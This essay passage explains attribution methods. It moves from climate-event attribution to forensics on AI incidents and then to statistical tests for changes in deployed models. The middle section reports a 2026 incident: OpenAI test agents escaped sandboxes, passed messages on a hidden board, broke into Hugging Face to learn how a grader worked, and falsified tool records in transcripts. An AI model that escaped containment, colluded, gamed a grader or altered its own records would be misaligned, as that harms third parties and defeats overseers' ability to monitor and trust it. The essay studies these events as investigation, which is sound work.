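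Correcting for confounding means adding (p₀ − q)/r, where q is the probability of the event if someone removed the cause every time, and r is the share of all occasions on which both the cause and the event occur. In the barometer example, q is 0.45 and r is 0.4, so the correction is −0.875 and the probability of necessity falls to zero, as it should. Finding q takes an experiment or a good model. In climate simulations, scientists set the greenhouse gases themselves, so the simulated weather can't influence them, and q equals p₀.

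The three formulas also fail if the cause sometimes prevents the event, in which case they give only lower bounds. Suppose that warm nights came in 3 years out of 24 in both climates, but in different years. The probability ratio would be 1 and the attributable fraction 0, even though none of the 3 events in the present climate would have happened without warming. Hannart and colleagues consider it physically unrealistic for human influence to prevent an event of a kind it makes more frequent. The same assumption would be riskier for a new instruction to an AI assistant, because the instruction may fix some errors while introducing others.

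One analysis of the 2003 heatwave uses return times of 1,250 years without human influence and 125 years with it, both picked from much wider ranges. It also redefines the event as at least one such summer in 200 years.

| Event | p₀ | p₁ | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm May nights in Ireland | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| The heatwave, in 2003 itself | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
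| At least one such heatwave in 200 years | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Human emissions were very likely necessary for the 2003 heatwave but far from sufficient, because such a summer was still rare in the warmer climate. For at least one such heatwave to occur in 200 years, emissions come close to being both necessary and sufficient. That calculation assumes the climate of 2003 lasted for two centuries, which Hannart and colleagues admit is unrealistic and probably overstates sufficiency.

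The relevant probability depends on the question. Courts ask whether an act was necessary for the harm. If someone fires a gun in a deserted place and happens to hit a person a kilometre away, the shot was a necessary cause of the injury, even though it was very unlikely to hit anyone. In a civil case, a probability of necessity above one half is enough, which corresponds to a probability ratio above 2. A planner who wants to know what will happen if emissions continue needs the probability of sufficiency. Some climate scientists have objected that weather events have many causes, so nobody can ever say that emissions caused one. Hannart and colleagues reply that the objection relies on a definition of cause that is far too strict, since it requires a cause to be both necessary and sufficient.

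### Two answers about the Russian heatwave

In 2010 western Russia had by far its warmest July on record, and about 55,000 people died. Dole and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the heatwave was "mainly natural in origin". The same year, Rahmstorf and Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the record would not have occurred without recent warming, and wrote that their results contradicted Dole's. In *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (2012), Otto, Massey and colleagues argued that both could be right.

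Using volunteers' computers, researchers compared 1,600 simulations of the 1960s with 1,200 of the 2000s. In the simulations, a heatwave as severe as the 2010 Russian heatwave occurred once every 99 years in the 1960s and once every 33 years in the 2000s. The probability ratio is 3 and the attributable fraction is two thirds, so most of the risk came from the warming. But the warming had made a 33-year heatwave only about 1°C hotter, and July 2010 was more than 5°C hotter than normal, so most of the extra heat was natural.

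A small rise in average temperature can make extreme heat much more likely. If July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.25°C, a July at least 5.2°C above average is at least 2.3 standard deviations out and occurs about once in 100 years. If the average rises by 1°C, the same temperature is less than 1.9 standard deviations above the new average, and a July at least that hot occurs about once in 32 years.

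The scientists also disagreed about whether the region had warmed. Dole and colleagues found no significant trend in July temperatures since 1880. Otto and colleagues compared only the more reliable records since 1950 with global temperature, and found that the region had warmed about 1.9 times as fast as the globe. They called their simulation results illustrative, partly because their model was 3°C too hot and they had to correct it.

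The size of the effect is also uncertain. Tandon describes a study led by Linda van Garderen that concluded the 2003 and 2010 heatwaves would have been 2.5 to 4°C cooler without climate change, far more than 1°C. The study's baseline was a world without climate change rather than the 1960s, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Confusing frequency with magnitude can also distort estimates of damage. Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, did about $90 billion of damage. Researchers multiplied this by the attributable fraction for the rainfall, about three quarters, and attributed $67 billion to climate change. This treats a slightly smaller storm as harmless, and some of the researchers later advised caution about the method. Wehner describes a flood model that instead removed the extra rain due to climate change, an estimated 19%. In that model, about 32%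 of the flooded homes in Houston's county would have stayed dry.

### The storyline approach

In the storyline approach, researchers take the event as given and ask how climate change affected it. They identify the conditions that produced it, such as a stationary high-pressure system or an unusually warm sea. They then simulate the event in a cooler world, keeping some of those conditions fixed. The result is usually an estimate of how much climate change altered the event's severity.

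ClimaMeter does something similar with weather records alone. *Climate change amplified the exceptional March 2026 North America heatwave*, from the French climate laboratory LSCE, compares 1950–1987 with 1988–2025 using patterns of air flow similar to the heatwave's. Since the patterns are about the same in both periods, any difference in temperature should come mostly from the change in climate.

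Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, argue that the risk-based method can't answer a question about one event, because it always replaces the event with a class of events. They compare this with deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry. The number of deaths each year followed the distribution that chance would produce, so an army interested in the total could reasonably treat them as random. But each death involved a particular horse and man, and a commanding officer facing the man's family could have thought of things that could have been done differently that day.

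Lloyd and Shepherd's climate example is the failure of the South American monsoon in the summer of 2013–14, when a high-pressure system cut off the flow of moisture. A risk-based study of the longer drought around it did not find enough evidence that climate change had raised the risk. Weather records and a large set of climate models generally indicated an increase, but two versions of another model indicated a decrease. Lloyd and Shepherd think that requiring all the evidence to agree is an impossibly high standard. They would rather explain what the high-pressure system did, and then how much climate change added to the heat and drought under it.

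Philip and colleagues use the risk-based method because a storyline doesn't show whether such events are becoming more frequent. The choice of method can make a large difference. The probability of a heatwave is the probability of the weather pattern multiplied by the probability of extreme heat under that pattern. Suppose that climate change makes extreme heat four times as likely under the pattern but makes the pattern itself half as common. Heatwaves of this kind become twice as likely, but a study that fixes the pattern would find a ratio of 4. Lloyd and Shepherd accept that their answers don't translate directly into future risk, and that explanations of single events can become "just-so stories".

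Holding the conditions fixed can also create a bias. The conditions behind a record event were close to ideal for producing it, so almost any change may weaken it, even one unrelated to its cause. Philip and colleagues suggest simulating a warmer world as well. If the event is weaker there too, the comparison with the cooler world is unreliable. An engineer who replays a failed run of an AI system without one of its instructions could similarly blame that instruction by mistake, because removing a harmless instruction might also have made the failure disappear.

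Storylines are most useful for events so extreme that a statistical model can give them zero probability both with and without climate change, which makes the ratio of the two probabilities 0/0. The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave broke some local records by more than 6°C. World Weather Attribution used the risk-based approach and estimated that climate change had made it at least 150 times more likely. Nicholas Leach and colleagues instead used a weather forecasting model and concluded that climate change had made the heatwave eight times as likely and 1.3°C hotter.

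Leach's method connects the storyline and risk-based approaches. A forecast that starts three days before the peak closely reproduces the actual weather, as in a storyline. One that starts two to four months earlier leaves the weather almost free to vary, as in a risk-based study. Tandon reports that advocates of storylines say the risk-based method misses real effects, while critics say the storyline method detects effects that aren't there. The dispute has eased, and many scientists now publish studies that use both.

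### Counterfactuals from machine learning

Some researchers replace the climate model with a machine-learning model trained on past weather. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* describes five such models, trained on 17,910 days of wildfires in California, including 380 on which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. For the counterfactual, the researchers lowered temperatures to pre-industrial levels, adjusted dryness to match, left wind and rain unchanged, and ran the models again. The five models gave very different estimates of fire risk despite similar predictive skill.

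On 42% of the days with extreme fire growth, the models differed on whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. Pooling many days brought the estimates much closer together, with probability ratios between 1.22 and 1.40, so the researchers recommend pooled estimates. Otherwise, each side in a lawsuit over one fire could pick the model that suited it.

The researchers also ran simulations with known answers and found that the usual measures of predictive skill were poor guides to accurate attribution. One common measure depends only on how well a model ranks days from safe to dangerous. Squaring every probability would leave the ranking unchanged but turn a probability ratio of 2 into 4.

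Calibration, which compares the average probability a model predicts with how often the event happens, was a better guide. Calibration error had a correlation of 0.87 with attribution error when the counterfactual was the pre-industrial climate, but 0.23 when it was a very hot future climate. The hot climate is a case of distribution shift, in which the data differ from those the model was trained on. The researchers advise against using machine learning for attribution if the shift is large.

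### Attribution without a detected trend

Stott and colleagues first established that people had probably warmed European summers, then estimated the human effect on the 2003 heatwave. Lloyd and Shepherd point out that a study of a single event has no such detection step, because its question already assumes that the event occurred. The IPCC's latest definition of attribution allows for such studies. Undorf, Dimitrova and colleagues explain in *Approaches, challenges, and applications of climate change impact attribution* that it covers the causes of observed changes or events.

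Without a trend, researchers have to base the attribution on knowledge of how the cause works. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so a warmer storm can drop more rain. The best estimate from three studies is that warming increased Hurricane Harvey's rain by 19%, about 2.5 times what the extra moisture alone would explain. According to Wehner, the rest probably comes from stronger winds, which make a storm more efficient at turning moisture into rain. Researchers can simulate a single storm this way even if nobody has attributed a trend in local rainfall to human activity, though Wehner is more confident in the result when independent teams agree.

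An attribution study can also find that climate change had no effect on an event. *Big Temps, Big Storms, and Climate Change* (Phillips, 2026) cites a study of the extreme rain in northern Italy in May 2023, which found that climate change had affected neither the rain's likelihood nor its severity.

World Weather Attribution still regards the weather records as essential, and its study of the January 2018 winter storms in Europe shows why. In its climate models, warming made such storms slightly more likely, but the records showed a large decrease in strong winds. The group thinks the wind slowed because more buildings, trees and wind turbines had made the land rougher, a change the models don't include. Anyone relying on the models alone would have blamed climate change for an increase in strong winds that had not happened.

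## Securing the evidence, with the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as the test case

Weather stations record temperatures whether or not anyone plans to attribute a heatwave, but an AI system leaves a usable record only if someone has arranged to keep one, and parts of it disappear within seconds. An investigator who arrives a month later may have little evidence beyond the harm itself.

### What to save

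The most important item is the transcript, the record of one run with its inputs, tool calls, outputs and, where kept, the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend a separate log for each part of the system, because the model's transcript doesn't include anything the harness removed before the model saw it. They also recommend keeping the exact versions of the model and its tools, and settings such as the random seed, because nobody can run the same system again without them.

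For tools, they ask developers to record the state of files and accounts before, during and after a run. Suppose an assistant orders two printers instead of one. It may have misread the request, or the customer may have left a printer in the shopping cart the week before. Developers can tell which happened only if they have a record of the cart before the run.

An investigator also needs a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six, from three incidents, in which its model Claude reached real systems during what was supposed to be a simulation. That is about one in 23,500. Without the total, six more cases next year would be as hard to interpret as the bank's raw complaint counts.

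Old transcripts are valuable too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the larger search found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept its users' conversations for 30 days by default. Under a similar limit, the test transcripts would have been deleted long before anyone searched them. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer when incidents are more likely or more damaging, for example when an agent makes purchases. Storage costs money and the logs contain private data, so some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps nothing, which may make an incident at one of those customers impossible to investigate.

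### What each level of access can establish

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can reach. Full access covers the model's weights and training data. Partial access covers the logs, instructions, documents and tool records of a deployed system, but not the model's internals. An investigator with no access sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

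They also rank evidence by how quickly it decays. A chip's memory contents may last only until the next request. The full text the model received, including retrieved documents, usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. Logs and document stores last longer, though staff keep editing the documents. Weights and training data last longest. Investigators should collect the most short-lived evidence first. The durable evidence is often the most informative about causes, but the developer usually holds it, so the people harmed tend to have the least evidence.

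In an invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, with full access, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator with no access can show that the assistant behaves this way systematically, but can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs. It then learns that the developer has updated the model, so the system that caused the harm may no longer exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, dated record that ties each observed behaviour to an exact version and configuration, but no standard for one exists.

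They offer their scheme as a first draft that nobody has tried on a set of real investigations. They describe the methods for tracing behaviour to training data as often approximate and hard to reproduce, so "high confidence" seems generous even for the developer. The scheme also doesn't address the conflict of interest that arises because the party with full access often has the most to lose from the answer.

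### The intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face is an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, with its usual safeguards switched off, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. The AI agents ran inside isolated computers and were supposed to work separately and offline. But many found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

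Evidence of trouble had been accumulating for two months. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May. In late May an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests and the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, a security team replaced the shared service, which cleared the board. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but the independent investigators later saw only one transcript from before the replacement. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

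Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that files the agents had stored with a third company contained Hugging Face credentials. It found them while following up an alert about its own network. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account.

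The best-supported attribution in the incident is whose agents were responsible, because two organisations kept separate records that matched on three points. Investigators needed other records to find out why the agents did it.

### Three investigations of one event

Hugging Face had no access to the models, but it had a detailed record of what they did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. For a later timeline, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from the attacking agent's logs on a code sandbox and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. A log of actions is good evidence of an attack's sequence and extent but weaker evidence of its purpose, because an agent that downloads a private dataset leaves the same trace whatever its reason.

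OpenAI had the models, their training history and its own server logs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises what the company concluded about the causes.

The third investigation was at least partly independent. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

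| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the models | None | Full, until it locked the main model away | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Main evidence | Log of about 17,600 actions | Test and training runs, server logs | Transcripts with reasoning, message board |
| Period covered | 9–13 July | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, almost all of it from 7 July |
| Strongest on | What the agents did to its systems | How the agents got out, and the link to Hugging Face | What the agents were trying to achieve |

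METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. The agents' reasoning changed the accepted explanation of the attack, which early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described as an attempt to steal the test solutions.

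The difference matters for prevention, and nobody could have learned of it from Hugging Face's log. Because the agents already had the answers, protecting the answers better would not have stopped them, but describing the grading accurately might have.

METR's conclusions also depended on which transcripts it received. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" as a result. To see what was still missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that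 agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that gaps within transcripts reduced the recorded share to a little over 90%.

Even the larger set contains only agents that used the board, though OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR could show that more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack. To learn why some agents used the board and most didn't, it would also have needed transcripts from agents that didn't.

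### A record that the agents could change

When ships stopped measuring sea temperature in buckets, the change in method introduced an error into the record. An AI agent, unlike the ocean, can alter the record of its own behaviour, and it may do so precisely when that behaviour is worth investigating.

Some of OpenAI's agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make those transcripts show something other than what had happened. METR found falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Its search missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. METR could not exclude subtler falsification, though it argued that agents capable of it would probably have left some intermediate attempts.

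OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Yet METR found the false records in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use logs separate from those transcripts, or if OpenAI's review missed these cases. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

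The message board has a similar weakness. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed any messages, partly because they had little reason to, but METR had no transcripts from those last days.

One safeguard is to compare several records when the agents could not have reached all of them. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. The agents' written reasoning may also be more trustworthy in this case than the tool records, because they showed little sign of trying to disguise it. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision, so it is closer to testimony than to a measurement.

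Almost no one read this material directly. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed much of the data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyses also tended to take the agent's point of view. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had been deceptive.

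GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out deliberate distortion. Hugging Face used an unrelated model, the Chinese open model GLM 5.2, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. An unrelated model also makes mistakes, but it has less in common with the agents under investigation. Having two unrelated models read the same transcripts would at least show where they disagree.

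### The causes OpenAI named, and the evidence for each

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also blames training rewards, missing safeguards and its own failure to act on early warnings. It does not estimate how much each factor contributed, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

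Strong evidence links impossible tasks to the agents' cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. METR found the same link in the transcripts, where agents typically turned to cheating after deciding that their task could not be done. METR also quotes ExploitGym's developers, who estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its grader accepted correct answers however the agent had obtained them, so some impossible tasks could have counted as solved.

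Having an impossible task was far from enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread them evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board.

Persistence is harder to separate from task difficulty, because an agent with an impossible task naturally works longer. But OpenAI itself set the agents' reasoning effort at different levels, and agents at higher levels joined the board more often. If each level had the same mix of tasks, this comparison is close to an experiment. The evidence about the research model is less clear. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on it, but it may have been more prone to such behaviour, or OpenAI may have launched more copies of it. OpenAI withheld some of the figures on how many agents it ran.

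OpenAI reviewed old transcripts and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which would encourage more of them. Reviewing the old transcripts with today's monitors keeps the measuring method the same throughout. But the rise shows only a correlation between the behaviour and training, and OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". Retraining the model without those rewards would be a better test.

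After the incident, OpenAI tested the effect of safeguards by running ExploitGym with the harness and instructions that its customers' models have. In these preliminary tests, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and if it was not the research model, the effect on that model could be smaller. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident.

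The missed warnings are well documented and undisputed. Whether an earlier response would have prevented the attack is a matter of judgement, because no one can rerun the decision of 27 June.

### What METR could not investigate

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether ExploitGym, a benchmark built by other people, had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The outside investigators could therefore confirm that the benchmark was partly to blame, but could not determine whether OpenAI's training was too.

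Investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. But although it preserved the weights, the most durable evidence, it prevented investigators from rerunning the model with one thing changed.

METR described a fuller inquiry in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to investigations that outsiders lead or at least review in depth. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether the agents deceived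 people or colluded. They would then look for the cause and ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

For a full investigation, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggests ablations, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. All this could take weeks or months, so METR proposes narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts. Its six days at OpenAI were closer to one of these early inquiries than to a full investigation.

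Jackson and Ford argue that the arrangement was inadequate. Three people had six days to review more than a million message-board entries, and the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering their data. Aviation investigators, by contrast, have legal powers to obtain evidence.

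Other companies had asked for more openness from the start. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded to know how the agents had justified their actions. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. OpenAI published a long report but limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and outsiders can check very little of the analysis.

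The case for the arrangement is that it produced results quickly. METR took no fee, and it describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied the data whose absence the team had criticised. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this influenced some of its decisions about the text, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission supports the critics' point that an investigator who depends on invitations has to consider whether it will be invited again.

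METR's inquiry into Anthropic may go further, because Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access to investigate its four incidents, including transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, and its other recent work on Anthropic deals with different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report and was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

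In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

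## Detecting that a deployed system's behaviour has changed

To tell whether an AI system has changed, its operator needs an estimate of the system's internal variability. Climate scientists estimate internal variability from control runs of climate models. The operator of an AI system can measure it on the system itself, but has to choose what to hold constant.

### Building a baseline

The simplest way to measure a system's normal variation is to send it the same input many times while it is unchanged. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and recorded the probability the model gave each possible next token. The probabilities fluctuated around a steady average because servers handle requests in varying batches and on different chips.

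Behaviour can vary much more over a long task. In one of Anthropic's security tests, an internal research model broke into a real company's systems and stopped after concluding that the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted the run from various points, the model usually continued the attack. The original run alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

A fixed set of test prompts covers more behaviours. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as checking whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. An operator can run the same 1,000 prompts every day for two months on an unchanged version and measure how much the daily scores vary. The operator can also use records of real traffic, or keep a random group of customers on the old version while everyone else moves to the new one.

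| Baseline | What stays the same | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one input | The system and the input | Anything that input doesn't trigger |
| Fixed test prompts | The questions | Failures for which nobody wrote a prompt |
| Past traffic | The way of counting failures | The difference between a worse system and harder questions |
| Held-back group | The date and the mix of customers | Faults that affect both groups |

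A bank that rents its model from a provider also risks the provider changing the model during the baseline period. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 rented models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Without confirmation from the providers, nobody knows how many of the 37 changes were real.

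### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the bank's assistant gives a wrong answer in 1.0% of conversations, and the bank wants to know whether an update has raised this to 1.2%. It compares the rate before the update, a, with the rate after it, b. The number of independent conversations it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (the chance of detecting a real change of this size). The result is about 43,000 conversations in each period.

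In that many conversations, the bank would expect 430 wrong answers before the update and 516 after it. Chance makes the difference between the two counts vary with a standard deviation of about 31, so the test requires a difference of at least 60. A real rise of this size would produce a difference of 86 on average, and the difference would exceed 60 about four times in five. With 10,000 conversations a week, the bank would need more than four weeks of data on each side of the update. Detecting a doubling to 2% would take only about 2,300 conversations on each side, or less than two days of data.

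The formula assumes that conversations are independent. If each customer has ten conversations that tend to go well or badly together, 43,000 conversations may contain little more information than 4,300 independent ones.

The assistant's underlying failure rate can also vary from day to day. Suppose it averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across days, and the bank compares the days before and after an update that changed nothing. The table gives the standard deviation of the difference between the two days, first under the test's assumptions and then its actual value.

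| Conversations on each day | Assumed (percentage points) | Real (percentage points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 11% |
| 43,000 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 85% |

More conversations make the false alarms worse, because they reduce the noise that the test allows for but not the difference between the two days. With a million conversations, the bank would measure the difference between Monday and Tuesday very precisely, even if the system had not changed.

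The bank can fix this by collecting data on more days. To detect a rise of 0.2 points with 80% power, it needs at least four days in each period even with unlimited conversations, and more if it must estimate the daily variation from the same data. Comparing whole weeks also prevents a difference between weekdays and weekends from looking like an effect of the update.

### Checking continuously

Most operators want to monitor a system continuously, not just after a particular update. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. The operator plots each week's failure rate and investigates when it falls outside limits set three standard deviations from the average. For the bank, ignoring variation between weeks, the limits are 0.7% and 1.3%. An unchanged assistant's failure rate would cross them about once in seven years. But if the underlying rate rose to 1.2%, the operator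 would wait five to six weeks on average for an alarm.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes faster. Each week the bank subtracts 1.1% from the failure rate and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it turns negative. If the alarm is set at a total of 0.25 percentage points, false alarms are about as rare as before, and the chart detects a rise to 1.2% in about three weeks.

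Chauvin and colleagues used a rule similar to a control chart. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They needed a high threshold because they had about 43 years of hourly readings across all the models combined, and a test at the 5% level every hour would have raised roughly 19,000 false alarms.

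Repeated checking also makes the comparison of two rates less reliable. If the bank tests its accumulating data ten times at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Sequential tests avoid this increase in false alarms, and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses one based on betting.

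In a simple version, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on every conversation that the failure rate is above 1%. The gambler's money grows by 20% with each failure and shrinks by about 0.2% with each success. If the true rate is 1%, the bet is fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The bank can therefore check after every conversation and declare a change if the gambler reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. If the rate has risen to 1.2%, this takes about 16,000 conversations on average. The test needs fewer conversations than the earlier figure of 43,000 mainly because it treats the old rate as exactly known and looks only for a rise.

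Richter and colleagues give the same prompts to an old and a new model, score the answers, and train a small neural network to bet on the difference. Operators can set a tolerance so that the test ignores changes too small to matter. The researchers tried the test on three small models by removing their safety training in stages and measuring how toxic the answers became. With up to 2,000 answers from the model Llama 3, the test detected even the slightest of these changes almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Detecting a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would take far more data, because it affects far fewer answers than removing safety training does.

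### Testing for any difference

All these tests need a score or a definition of failure. Two-sample tests are more general, because they check whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared methods for detecting distribution shift in the data given to image classifiers. They altered two standard image collections, for instance by adding noise or removing some of the images in one category, and tested whether each method detected the shift. The best method passed the images through an already trained classifier and compared its outputs for the old and new data, which was easier than comparing thousands of pixels. They also pointed out that data shift constantly in practice and that many shifts are harmless. For example, if a bank's customers start asking its AI assistant about mortgages, the distribution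 of questions has shifted, but the assistant may answer just as well as before.

To detect changes in language models, researchers have mostly tested their outputs. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare two sets of answers by counting the positions at which the texts differ. Later results have been mixed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the test to providers that secretly substitute a compressed version of a model to save money. The test's power to detect the substitution stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone. They also found that the same model could look different on different serving software.

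In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that works better because it uses inputs for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change in the model then alters which token is more likely. They monitored 53 models through their APIs for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the provider's public log, which showed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per model per year.

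These methods can be too sensitive for diagnosing incidents. The one that Chauvin and colleagues used in 2025 could detect a single step of extra training, a change few customers would notice. It can't show whether the answers have become better or worse. Operators can probably best use it to confirm that the system didn't change during the baseline period, and to decide when to run a fuller test.

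*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what an operator wants to know. A language model reads pairs of answers from two versions and describes in words how they differ, for example that the new version gives more warnings. The researchers test that description on answers the language model has not read, and correct for the number of descriptions they test. Testing on unread answers serves the same purpose as Hasselmann's rule of fixing the pattern in advance.

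### The flattering update of April 2025

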